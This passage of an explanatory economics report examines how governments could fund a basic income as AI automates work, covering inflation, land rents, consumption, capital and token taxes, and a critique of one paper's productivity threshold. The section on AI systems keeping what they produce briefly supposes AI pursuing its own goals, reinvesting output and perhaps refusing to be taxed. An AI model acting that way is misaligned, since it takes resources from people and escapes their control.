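If people spend each dollar as often as before, prices rise only when the money supply grows faster than output. If the money supply grows by 50% while output doubles, prices fall by a quarter.

Musk did not say how the government would fund the cheques, but his reference to the money supply suggests it would create the money instead of taxing for it. The American money supply, including most bank deposits, is roughly $23 trillion. Creating $4.3 trillion a year for the floor payment would increase it by 19% in the first year and almost triple it in ten. To keep prices level, output would have to grow by an average of about 11% a year over that decade, compared with its usual 2% or 3%. The replacement payment would require growth of 62% in the first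 year and an average of about 22% a year over the decade.

An economy in which machines do all the work might reach such rates. But the supply of goods would have to grow as fast as the payments, and people need the payments as soon as they lose their jobs.

Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls Musk's prediction possible but "wishful thinking", because nobody can rely on it year after year. He expects that the government will at some point have to discourage spending by wealthier people, and thinks well-targeted taxes are the best way. If an economy can produce 100 units of goods and a basic income leads its recipients to buy 20 more, other people must buy 20 fewer unless production rises. With a tax, the government can choose who buys less. With inflation, anyone whose income lags behind prices has to buy less, as happened to Iranians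 on a fixed payment.

The magazine Reason accepts that AI will push prices down but objects that the cheques would discourage people from finding new work. Neither reply separates the goods that robots can make from those they cannot. Semafor joked that under Musk's plan everyone could live in a penthouse. Robots could build many flats, but penthouses would stay scarce because each building has only one top floor.

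### Land and other things that machines cannot multiply

If machines make most goods cheap, people may use the money they save to compete for whatever is still scarce, such as homes in popular places. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this happens. The model has a fixed amount of a basic resource, which people can either consume directly or use to make an automated good. It also has something in fixed supply, such as well-placed land. As machines improve, each unit of the automated good takes less of the resource to make. Song shows that

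rent on land = (β ÷ γ) × (M − spending on the automated good)

M is the total amount of the resource, β measures how much people care about land, and γ measures how much they care about consuming the resource directly. Rents therefore rise only if total spending on the automated good falls. A lower price alone may not reduce that spending, because people may buy more of the good.

Suppose M is 100, people care equally about land and the resource, and they start by spending 40 on the automated good. Its price then halves.

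| Amount of the automated good that people buy | Spending on it | Rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 40 | 60 |
| The same amount | 20 | 80 |
| Twice as much | 40 | 60 |
| Three times as much | 60 | 40 |

The effect on rents depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. A family that already has enough clothes and appliances will spend the savings on a better location, as will its neighbours, and rents will rise. If people instead want far more of the good when it gets cheaper, making it uses up resources they could otherwise have used to bid for land. Even if the automated good became free, rent in this example could not rise above 100, so the model does not support predictions that rents would rise without limit.

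Computing power may or may not behave like land. In Song's model, the owners of a fixed stock of chips lose their rents if better technology gets more and more work out of each chip, but keep them if total output still has a hard limit and demand is high enough to reach it.

A basic income affects who gets land as well as what it costs. Once people's spending on the automated good has settled, the share of land each person uses is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. Suppose the two have equal weight and 100 people have equal purchasing power, but one of them owns all the land. The owner uses 50.5% of it and each of the others uses 0.5%, so equal cash alone would leave those 99 people with half of an equal share.

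Paying the poor does not necessarily raise rents, however. If a tax on richer people funds the payments, the effect on rents depends on which group spends more of an extra dollar on automated goods. If the poor do, the transfer reduces total spending on land, and rents fall.

These results come from a simple model with no construction, no monopolies and only one scarce good. Real cities can build upwards, and cheap robot builders might make that easier where planning rules allow it. There is a hint of the same pressure in the Kenyan villages. People who received cash there valued their land more highly, by more than the amount they had received, although they owned no more of it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute some of the increase to new buildings and other improvements, and some of it probably to a belief that the same land would now sell for more. These values are the owners' own estimates,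 not sale prices.

Musk's claim could therefore be true of average prices but not of the prices paid by the people it is meant to reassure. Suppose somebody spends a floor payment of $16,000 a year on $10,000 of rent and $6,000 of machine-made goods. If rents rise by 40% and machine-made goods become 40% cheaper, a price index that gives the two equal weight shows no inflation. The same purchases now cost this person $17,600, which is $1,600 more than the payment. To prevent that, a government would have to raise the payment in line with the prices of what recipients buy, or get more homes built where people want to live.

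## Which taxes still raise money when wages shrink

Raising a basic income as rents rise takes money, and about three quarters of American federal revenue now comes from taxing work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that as machines take over production, governments could mainly tax what people buy instead. Taxes on capital would supplement this, becoming the main source of revenue only if AI systems started keeping most of the output for themselves.

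### The most that a wage tax can raise

Korinek and Lockwood assume that a share α of output goes to the owners of capital and the remaining 1 − α to workers. A tax on wages at rate τ collects τ × (1 − α) of output. A higher rate takes more of each dollar of pay but leads people to work less, which shrinks output and pay. If the size of that response, ε, is 0.5, cutting take-home pay per hour by 10% reduces hours by about 5%.

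Output falls by less than hours do, because the machines are still there. If labour's share is 30%, a 1% fall in hours lowers output by about 0.3%. Revenue therefore moves in proportion to

τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

The first part grows with the tax rate and the second part shrinks. Revenue peaks at a rate of 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the ceiling:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

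| Capital share (α) | Tax rate that raises most, with ε = 0.5 | Most that wage taxes can raise, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46 |
| 70% | 87% | 26 |
| 90% | 95% | 10 |

Governments would want to stay well below this ceiling, because at a capital share of 40%, the 77% tax would leave output more than a third lower than with no tax. The true ceiling is probably lower, because Korinek and Lockwood hold the stock of machines fixed, whereas in Daruich and Fernández's model a heavy tax on wages also reduced saving.

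Federal spending and the floor payment together come to 36.6% of GDP. By this formula, wage taxes alone could not cover that once labour's share fell below about 45%, and below about 14.5% they could not cover even the floor payment. At that point wage taxes raise little mainly because there is little pay to tax, rather than because people work less. At a capital share of 90%, they could raise at most 10% of output if nobody cut their hours and 9.5% if people did.

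These are shares of output, so if growth raised total pay in dollars, wage taxes would bring in more money than today while applying to a smaller share of output.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes because they leave the reward for saving unchanged. Suppose an investor has $150,000 and the government adds a 50% tax to the price of everything. The investor can buy $100,000 worth of goods now, or invest until the money doubles and buy $200,000 worth. Waiting doubles what the money buys, just as it would without the tax. If the government instead taxed investment income at 50%, the $150,000 would grow only to $225,000, and the investor could buy only 50% more by waiting.

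In this example the consumption tax has the same effect as a one-third tax on all wages plus a one-time levy of one third on existing wealth. For a consumption tax of τ, both rates are τ ÷ (1 + τ). As wages disappear, most of what remains is the levy on existing wealth, which cannot discourage people from building up wealth they already have. A government could impose the levy openly, but Korinek and Lockwood set that option aside because owners would call it expropriation and fear another levy.

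Korinek and Lockwood show that a government could replace any tax on the ordinary return to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people share the same basic preferences about saving, that their earning power never changes and that they can borrow freely. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that people who cannot borrow or save would gain nothing from abolishing capital taxes and would still pay higher prices. Many of the people a basic income is meant to help are in that position, although the payment itself could compensate them for the higher prices.

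American governments at all levels collect about 25% of GDP in tax. Consumption is about two thirds of income, so raising all of that tax from consumption would take a rate of 37.5%. The basic income that Rossbach and Widerquist costed has a gross cost of 16.6% of GDP. Adding it would raise the total to 41.6% of GDP and the rate to about 62%.

Even that rate is too low if the payment has to keep its buying power. With prices 62% higher, $16,000 buys only what $9,900 would buy without the tax. Workers would recover some of this loss because they would no longer pay income or payroll tax, but a person who lives on the payment wouldn't owe those taxes anyway. If the government raised the payment in line with prices, the consumption tax would have to reach about 83%, even if nothing else in the budget went up.

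Both rates assume that the tax reaches every purchase. If evasion and errors removed 15% of the revenue, as Pomerleau assumed for Yang's value-added tax, the 62% rate would have to rise to 73%. High rates also encourage people to switch to things the government cannot tax, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher, an example Korinek and Lockwood give. The harm from such changes tends to grow with the square of the rate, so it would be nearly three times as large at 62% as at 37.5%. Governments could limit this harm by setting higher rates on goods that go with time-consuming activities, but most economists now think this is not worth the trouble.

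The discussant at the paper's presentation, Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl, was less worried. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) notes that most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and that Americans can deduct so much of their saving that for most households the income tax already resembles a consumption tax. Weinzierl expects that an economy made rich by AI would need only fairly low rates. This is compatible with the 62% figure, which is for an economy of today's size, but the low rates depend on the economy growing rich before wages disappear.

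Weinzierl thinks the harder problem is that most people would no longer work, and doubts that a large basic income would help societies through that change. He suggests using the revenue to subsidise work instead, including tasks that people find meaningful but nobody pays for now. But topping up the $4,000 worker of the earlier example to the level of the floor payment costs $12,000 a year, three quarters of the payment, so the government would still need a new tax of roughly the same size.

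### Taxing capital, rents and land

Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on capital income becomes justified once the consumption tax is as high as evasion and administration allow, because a government that wants to redistribute more then has no better tool. A very small tax on capital income barely changes how much people save but moves money from the largest owners to everyone else, so the best rate is above zero. The exact rate depends on how much investment the country is willing to lose.

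As wages shrink, a tax on capital also raises more relative to a tax on wages at the same rate. The table shows the tax needed to raise 13.5% of GDP, the gross cost of the floor payment, on top of existing taxes and assuming no change in behaviour.

| What the government taxes | Share of GDP now | Rate needed | Share if labour receives a tenth | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits | 53% | 25% | 10% | Over 100% |
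| Consumption | 67% | 20% | 67%, if spending holds up | 20% |
| Capital income | 47% | 29% | 90% | 15% |
| Land and natural resources | Under 5% | Over 100% | Unknown | Unknown |

The actual rates on capital income would be noticeably higher, because some of that income only pays for replacing worn-out machines. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to 40% of GDP, the 20% rate on consumption would rise to 34%.

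Economists usually divide capital income into a normal return, which investors need before they will build something, and economic rent, which is anything above that. If a company would build a data centre for a return of 8% a year and earns 20%, the other 12 percentage points are rent. The government could tax away all of that rent and the company would still build the data centre, but a tax that cut the return below 8% would stop the project.

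The two are hard to tell apart from outside. A 20% return may be the reward for a risky investment on which four other companies lost money. One solution is a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once but not the interest on their loans. At a rate of 30%, a company that invests $100 saves $30 in tax, so it puts in $70 of its own money and keeps 70% of the proceeds. Its return on its own money is the same as it would be without the tax, and the government is in effect a partner in the project. But the government also has to share the losses, by paying companies that have no profit to deduct from, and Korinek and Lockwood consider that hard to do in practice.

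Land is the textbook case of rent because taxing it cannot reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and data that nobody can reproduce. These tax bases are attractive but small. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that has long been flat. If so, even a 100% tax would cover well under half of the floor payment. If rents rise, as Song's model allows, land would become a better tax base when recipients most needed the money.

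Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a government that cannot separate rent from the normal return should tax the two together, at a higher rate than it would choose if there were no rent. Raising the rate still discourages some investment, but part of the revenue comes from rent, which would have existed anyway.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also proposes taxing capital. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising taxes on capital gains. He expects AI to make growth so fast and robust that the usual worry about taxing investment would matter much less.

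Amodei gives no rates for these taxes. Corporate income tax raised $452 billion in fiscal 2025, and taxes on long-term capital gains and qualified dividends raised about $271 billion in 2025. To pay the gross cost of the floor payment, they would together have to raise an extra $4.3 trillion or so, roughly six times what they raise now. Higher rates alone could not do that, because six times the present rates would be well over 100%. The plan therefore relies on profits multiplying and on the government being able to tax them. A capital gains tax collects only when owners sell, and a tax on "relevant companies" might miss much of the gain if competition among AI suppliers passes it on to their customers, as in Price and Suresh's second case.

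Weinzierl is closer to Amodei than to Korinek and Lockwood on this point. He argues that taxes also serve to make an economic system legitimate to the people who live under it, which would explain why most countries tax profits and dividends although standard theory advises against it. He expects much stronger demand for such taxes if a few owners of AI become enormously rich. This is a good political argument, but it doesn't address the risk that capital will leave the country. Growiec and colleagues warn that without international cooperation the likely result would be tax havens and creative accounting.

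### Robots, chips and tokens

Several politicians and executives would rather tax the technology itself. Korinek and Lockwood argue that whether this makes sense depends on who uses the technology. Taxing a warehouse's robots raises the cost of all the goods that pass through the warehouse and discourages the investment that makes the country richer, whereas taxing a robot cleaning service that a household buys is an ordinary consumption tax. They would apply the same rule to AI, taxing what people buy for themselves and exempting what businesses buy, which an existing value-added tax can do.

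The most discussed proposal in 2026 was a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure and price what their models read and write. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several versions. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge per token, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. Amodei floated a 3% levy on revenue from AI models.

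If token prices keep falling quickly, a fixed tax per token would soon exceed the price of the tokens. Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan whom Wossnig quotes, estimates that the price has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a $1 tax on a million tokens that cost $10 would start at 10% of the price. A year later the tokens would cost five cents, and the tax would be twenty times the price. Companies also write the software that splits text into tokens, so they could redefine the unit and report fewer tokens.

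A tax set as a percentage of token sales avoids those problems but cannot raise enough. For a 10% surcharge to pay for the floor payment, Americans would have to spend $43 trillion a year on tokens, which is more than the country's GDP.

Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax might reduce inequality in the short run even more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own the leading AI companies. But in their framework, AI software's share of national income eventually falls to zero, which leaves the tax almost nothing to apply to. They would tax chips, robots and other equipment instead.

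Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing chips and robots while people are still the main consumers, but they address a different question from Growiec and colleagues. Korinek and Lockwood ask which tax would raise the money with the least lost investment. Growiec and colleagues ask which tax would narrow inequality most, and leave out how investors would respond. A government in a hurry might accept some lost investment, because a tax on equipment is easier to set up quickly than a 60% consumption tax.

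Governments could also charge for equipment before it is made. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which countries would cap the number of robots and chips, auction permits to make them and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". A permit would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits because companies would have to buy it before they could start production. The cap would also slow growth, as its designers intend.

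Electricity is the easiest of these tax bases to measure, since utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' power use. It is harder to decide which electricity use counts as AI, because a search engine's servers, for instance, also produce data that companies use to train models. Faivre and Cen add that any tax has a practical advantage, because Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority, while other AI legislation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

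### Taxes and the incentive to automate

Some supporters hope that a basic income, or the tax that funds it, would also slow the loss of jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that it would not. Theirs is one of the models in which competing firms automate more than is good even for their owners.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and an AI system does the same work for $30, so a firm saves $70 by switching. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven similar firms share the market, the firm that automated loses $5 of that and the other six lose $30 between them.

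Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms stop automating at some point. With the illustrative costs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use, each of seven firms automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. The firms know this, but one that holds back gives up its own savings and still suffers from its rivals' layoffs, so no promise between them to automate less would hold.

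A basic income doesn't change this calculation. It goes to people with and without jobs, so it adds the same amount to the industry's sales whether or not a firm lays anyone off. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change it either. If the government takes 30% of profits, it takes 30% of the gain from automating a task and bears 30% of the cost, so the choice that gave the highest profit before the tax still does after it.

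In the example, a tax on each automated task would have to be $30, the loss that each firm inflicts on its rivals, to make firms stop at automating 35% of tasks. It would raise $10.50 for every $100 of the original wage bill, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would spend on retraining. Payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs, such as wage insurance, also narrow the gap, because they replace some of the lost spending. For the same reason, a guaranteed income should narrow it more than a basic income would.

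The model describes a whole economy less well. Its basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem survives when owners spend some of their income there. The model still faces the same objection as Martin Ford's argument about lost customers, that money leaving one industry goes somewhere else. The layoff trap is therefore more plausible for shops and restaurants in the middle of an abrupt transition than for a country over decades. Korinek and Lockwood see a similar limit to robot taxes. They accept that such a tax might steer companies towards technology that helps workers, but expect it to stop working once labour has lost most of its value.

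The result on profit taxes is good news for a government that only needs revenue, because a tax that leaves firms' decisions unchanged raises money without shrinking the economy. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxes on rent for the same reason. Anyone who wants to slow automation needs a different tax, and if that tax worked, its base would keep shrinking.

### When AI systems keep what they produce

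Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax depends on people consuming most of what the economy makes. They also consider a later stage when people no longer do. A few owners might already have everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income, or AI systems might pursue their own goals and put the output into more machines. A government could then not raise much from taxing either wages or consumption.

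A lower tax on AI capital can eventually raise more each year than a higher one, because it leaves more capital to grow. Suppose the capital is worth $100 and would grow to $120 in a year. A 4% tax takes $4.80 and leaves $115.20, while a 10% tax takes $12 and leaves $108. The 10% tax funds larger annual payments to people for about 15 years, after which the 4% tax does. After 30 years, the 4% tax funds payments almost three times as large a year.

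In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. It does not depend on how productive the AI is. If people are less willing to go without now for a much richer future, the best rate rises, to about 11% in one example. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital as well as the year's gain, so the 4% rate takes about a quarter of the $20 gain and the 11% rate about two thirds, which is heavier than today's taxes on profits.

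Weinzierl found this stage confusing and asks why AI systems would let anyone tax them if they, rather than people, controlled the economy. Korinek and Lockwood simply assume that the government can still collect. Their result is more useful if a few people own the AI and reinvest nearly everything, since a government could still tax those people. It would also apply to a non-profit that ran the AI for everyone's benefit and had to decide how much to pay out each year.

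### Countries that import their AI

Most countries could lose the income from automation much sooner than that, because foreigners own the leading AI companies. Growiec and colleagues point out that the distribution of income among a country's residents is the same whether foreign shareholders or autonomous machines keep the money.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated such a country with Britain in mind. In the model, robots and AI gradually take over the work of 2,000 households. Foreign companies own the AI and charge well above what it costs to run. In the mature economy, these licence fees send about 13% of national output abroad every year. Companies at home deduct the fees as a business cost, so corporation tax collects almost nothing.

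| Tax | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| None on AI or robots | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI revenue tax together | 5.2 | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be where the work is, but competition keeps the profit from them low. The taxes on AI revenue and licence fees reach the income directly, and they raise the same amount wherever the servers are because they apply to what the country's customers pay. A wealth tax on residents would raise nothing from that income, because the owners live elsewhere.

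The last column shows a slower loss. The simulation takes the extreme case, in which the foreign owners use their fees to buy up the country's companies. Without a tax, they end up with more than two thirds of its capital. If they spent all the money on the country's exports instead, they would own none of the capital, but the country would have less to invest and its output would be about 30% lower.

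Even 5.2% of output would cover only about three fifths of the £4,800 a year that Nicholson discussed for each British adult, which would cost 8.5% of GDP. The 5.2% also depends on Wossnig's assumption, which he calls illustrative, that AI companies can keep a quarter of the value of the office work done with their systems. If these companies could charge more as the economy came to depend on them, their fees could reach a quarter of output or more, and there would be more to tax.

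Collecting the money would also be harder than the table suggests. Owners can book fees through a low-tax country, which Wossnig found could cut revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3% in a version with heavier taxes. Owners might also offer less capable AI in a country that taxes them, and even a modest response lowered output by about a fifth. The 30% rate on licence fees is higher than most tax treaties allow. The United States treats taxes of this kind as discrimination against its companies. Wossnig reports that, under American pressure, Canada has repealed its digital services tax and India has dropped a similar levy.

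Korinek and Lockwood's rule that businesses should be exempt would remove most of the base of Wossnig's tax, because businesses pay most of the licence fees. But the rule is meant to protect investment, and a fee far above the cost of the service is largely rent, which Korinek and Lockwood would tax heavily. Stronger evidence that AI companies charge monopoly prices would therefore strengthen the case for the tax.

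Wossnig also simulated a market in which free, openly available models force prices down. The foreign owners then collect less in fees and buy up less of the country, and the government has nothing left to collect from them. Growiec and colleagues expect a similar fall in AI software prices everywhere. Residents would then gain through cheaper goods and services, and a value-added tax could collect part of that gain without any treaty or trade dispute. But the tax depends on residents' spending, which might be small if most people had lost their wages and foreigners also owned the chips and robots.

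The United States faces an easier version of the problem. When Wossnig assumed that the owners of the same AI lived in the country rather than abroad, the income stayed there and became more concentrated. An annual wealth tax of 5% then brought inequality back down to about the level with foreign owners. The government can tax domestic owners' wealth because it can find them, although the tax also gives them a reason to leave.

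## How productive automation must be to pay for a basic income

Whichever tax a government chooses, machines must earn enough to fund a basic income. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) that AI must become about 5.6 times as productive as existing automation, at the tasks machines can do, before its proceeds could pay every American adult $12,000 a year. That assumes the government collects about a seventh of the machines' net income. If it collected a third, 3.2 times would be enough.

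### From tasks to a threshold

Nayebi treats the economy as a long list of tasks. Machines do a fixed 42% of them and people do the rest. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as when a hospital with excellent scanners still needs nurses. Output is

output = A × [(γ × a)^(1 − ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − a)^(1 − ρ) × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

Here a is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines, L is human work and A is general efficiency. The exponent ρ, about −0.52, reflects how hard it is to replace one task with another. γ is AI's productivity on the machines' tasks, and equals 1 for automation before AI.

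The next step is the share of output that goes to the owners of the machines:

capital share = a^(1 − ρ) × A^ρ × (K ÷ output)^ρ × γ^(1 − ρ)

Nayebi assumes that Americans save 22% of output, that machines lose 5.6% of their value a year and that productivity grows by 1.1% a year. These rates keep the stock of machines at about 3.3 years' worth of output. With γ at 1, the machines' owners earn about 14% of output, far below the 47% left for capital today, according to official figures. If γ doubles, their share rises to 40%.

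The government can't collect all of this. Some of it, c, goes on running the systems and complying with regulations, and the government gets only a fraction of the rest, which is its public capture. The payment is affordable if

payment as a share of GDP ≤ public capture × (1 − c) × capital share

Paying $12,000 to every adult costs 11% of GDP. Nayebi sets public capture at 14.5%, to match what large companies pay in federal corporate tax, and c at 60%, based on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs. Solving for γ gives

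γ = [0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.40 × 0.14)]^0.66 ≈ 5.6

The exponent 0.66 is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, and comes from a review of American studies. Varying it within that review's range gives a threshold of 4.9 to 6.4, and varying the running costs gives 4.8 to 7.6.

Nayebi's capture figure of 14.5% is already optimistic. It is the middle of a range from *Corporate Income Tax* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that profitable large companies paid between 13% and 16% of their profits in federal tax from 2008 to 2012. In 2018, after Congress cut the headline rate from 35% to 21%, they paid 8.9%, and a third of them owed nothing. At 8.9%, the threshold would be 7.7.

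### More than everything

Suppose the economy produces $100 and the owners of machines receive all of it. Running costs take $60, and the government collects 14.5% of the other $40, or $5.80. The basic income costs $11. At the same rates, the owners would have to receive about $190 for the government to collect that much, which is more than the economy produces.

So no level of AI productivity can meet the American threshold of 5.6. The table applies the same check to the tax rates Nayebi uses to compare countries. The first three columns are Nayebi's, and the last two follow from the affordability condition.

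| Tax rate used as a baseline | Public capture | AI productivity needed | Most the government could collect, % of GDP | Capital share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 9% | 7.7 | 3.6 | 306% |
| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 | 5.8 | 190% |
| Singapore | 17% | 5.0 | 6.8 | 162% |
| Sweden | 20.6% | 4.4 | 8.2 | 133% |
| Norway | 22% | 4.2 | 8.8 | 125% |
| Japan | 29.7% | 3.5 | 11.9 | 93% |
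| One-third benchmark | 33% | 3.2 | 13.2 | 83% |

If public capture is 27.5% or less, no level of AI productivity is enough to fund the payment, and this is the case in five of the seven rows. In the other two, the payment is affordable only if capital receives more than four fifths of national income.

The mistake comes from holding the stock of machines at 3.3 years' output as γ changes. In the production function, capital's share can never reach 100%, because people still do 58% of the tasks and earn something for them. But the share given by the formula keeps rising with γ and passes 100% when γ is just over 3.6. Above that value, no economy fits both equations. In the current version of the paper, which has a new title, the proof still lets the share rise without limit. Nayebi acknowledges leaving out new kinds of work and the shifting of profits abroad, but doesn't mention this problem.

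The country comparison also mixes the rate that American companies actually pay with headline rates for most of the other countries. Nayebi partly concedes this weakness by calling the rates stylised. At its own headline rate of 21%, the United States would have a threshold of about 4.4, the same as Sweden's. Singapore and Abu Dhabi also take in more than their tax rates alone would raise, because their governments own large investments.

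Another problem is that γ does not measure how well machines do their tasks. If the number of machines and workers stays the same, doubling γ in Nayebi's production function reduces output by about 36%. Because ρ is negative, a higher γ makes the economy need more of the machines' tasks without helping the machines do them. Economists usually model a better machine by multiplying what it produces. Output then rises, but at a γ of 5.6 the owners' share falls from 14% to about 6%. This is the recovery in labour's share that Growiec and colleagues expect while any essential task still needs people. Nayebi rejects this version because it makes AI's capability look least important where tasks are hardest to substitute. But that result follows from the economics, and it means that better AI on a fixed list of tasks pays for a basic income mainly by making the country richer.

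The 60% deduction for running costs, on the other hand, is too large for a whole economy. When an AI company spends $60 on chips and electricity, the government can also tax the chip maker and the power company that receive the money. With no deduction, a capture of 14.5% could raise up to 14.5% of GDP, and the payment would require a capital share of 76%, which is at least possible. But the payment would then use all the government's revenue from capital, which already funds other things.

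### Market power and smaller payments

Nayebi also finds that monopoly makes the payment easier to fund. If a few firms supply all the AI, they can charge more than it costs them, and the government can collect part of the extra profit. In the model, pure profit takes a share of output equal to

1 ÷ (number of equal-sized firms × ε)

where ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when prices rise. Nayebi sets it at 1, so a monopolist's profit equals the whole of national output, and the profits of ten firms together equal a tenth of it. By the formula, the threshold falls from 5.6 to 5.4 with ten firms, 4.5 with two and 3.4 with one.

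Market power doesn't get around the limit, because the $5.80 was already the most the government could collect if owners received everything, whether as profit or as a return on machines. At a threshold of 3.4, the monopolist's profit is 100% of output and the owners of machines earn another 90%, which again adds up to 190%. Market power can still help while wages are a large part of income, because it moves money from workers and customers to firms that the government can tax. Nayebi doesn't recommend it, since it also leaves customers and governments dependent on a few suppliers.

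The best-supported conclusion is that raising public capture from a low level matters more than waiting for better AI. The corrected arithmetic strengthens this conclusion, because better AI does not help at all when capture is below 27.5%. Smaller payments are also within reach. Nayebi calculates that a payment costing 5% of GDP has a threshold of about 3.3 at today's capture, which corresponds to a capital share of 86%. It would give each adult about $5,500 a year, roughly a third of the floor payment.

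### The same question without a production function

The budget condition gives a more transparent answer. The floor payment has a gross cost of 16.6% of GDP if children receive half-payments. If GDP doubles, the cost falls to 8.3% of GDP if the payment only keeps its purchasing power, but stays at 16.6% if the payment rises in line with GDP. The replacement payment, which goes only to adults, would cost 22.5% of GDP in the first case and 45% in the second.

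The table shows the tax rate on capital income that would cover each payment. The lowest capital share, 35%, is a cautious estimate of today's share, since some of the 47% in the official statistics only replaces worn-out equipment. The lower half adds other public spending of 25% of GDP, about what American governments at all levels now collect in tax, and assumes the tax on capital income covers both that spending and the basic income.

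| What the tax on capital pays for | Cost, % of GDP | Rate at a capital share of 35% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor payment, GDP doubled, indexed to prices | 8.3 | 24% | 14% | 9% |
| Floor payment, indexed to GDP | 16.6 | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Replacement payment, GDP doubled, indexed to prices | 22.5 | 64% | 38% | 25% |
| Replacement payment, indexed to GDP | 45 | 129% | 75% | 50% |
| **With other public spending** | | | | |
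| Floor payment, GDP doubled, indexed to prices | 33.3 | 95% | 56% | 37% |
| Floor payment, indexed to GDP | 41.6 | 119% | 69% | 46% |
| Replacement payment, GDP doubled, indexed to prices | 47.5 | 136% | 79% | 53% |
| Replacement payment, indexed to GDP | 70 | 200% | 117% | 78% |

In the upper half of the table, at a capital share of 90%, an 18% tax covers the floor payment, a lower rate than the federal tax on corporate profits. But that rate leaves out schools, hospitals, the army and existing pensions. When labour earns only a tenth of income, taxes on capital would have to fund nearly all of these as well, which raises the rate to 46%.

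The rates in the lower half of the table are higher than needed if people still earn wages, because the government can tax those too. With a 25% tax on wages, paying for the floor payment indexed to GDP and other spending would take a 72% tax on capital if capital's share of income is 35%, 53% if it is 60%, and 43% if it is 90%. Even 43% is about twice the European Union's average tax rate on capital income, which Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) put at about 20% in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, compared with 37% on labour income. With a capital share of 90%, those average rates would raise about 22% of output. Without consumption taxes, that wouldn't cover even the other spending in the table.

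Replacing worn-out machines, which takes about 18% of GDP by Nayebi's figures, pushes these rates up further. If the government taxed only what was left, the 46% rate would become 58%. Chips last only a few years, so an economy that ran on them might have to set aside more for replacements. The table also leaves out the investment that high taxes would discourage.

### Indexing to prices, wages or GDP

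The results in the two halves of the table differ greatly depending on how the payment grows. Its growth could matter more than the starting amount, because a government can make almost any basic income affordable by letting it grow more slowly than the economy.

Growiec and colleagues point out that a payment fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, as Iran's did under high inflation. Indexing it to prices would let recipients keep buying the same goods, but a payment of $16,000, now about 17% of GDP per head, would be about 6% if GDP per head tripled. Recipients would then have to compete with richer machine owners for homes and doctors' time, which machines can't increase the supply of.

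Many pension systems link benefits to wages instead. This works when wages rise with the economy, but automation can make output grow faster than wages. Bastani and colleagues simulate an EU economy in which machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by about 12% and wages by only 2.8%. Cash benefits initially cost 17.6% of output, and that share falls by about 2 percentage points if benefits follow prices and by 1.5 points if they follow wages. If the capital stock can't grow, wages fall by 9% to 10%, and a basic income linked to them would also fall, even though people would need it more.

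Indexing to GDP gives recipients a constant share of what the country produces. The most generous option is to index the payment to capital income. At a capital share of 35%, the floor payment takes 47% of capital income. If that percentage stayed the same as capital's share rose to 90% of GDP, the payment would cost about 43% of GDP, almost as much as the replacement payment costs today. The tax rate wouldn't change, but the payment would grow faster than the economy. Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income funded by taxing capital needs this kind of indexation to keep inequality down over the long run. They also expect capital owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their income or GDP.

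### How much growth would be enough

If the payment follows prices and other public spending follows GDP, the growth a country needs is

GDP multiple = payment's share of GDP today ÷ (tax rate × capital share − other spending's share)

At a capital share of 90%, with other spending at 25% of GDP, the multiples are as follows.

| Tax rate on capital income | Floor payment | Replacement payment |
|---|---|---|
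| 25% | Never | Never |
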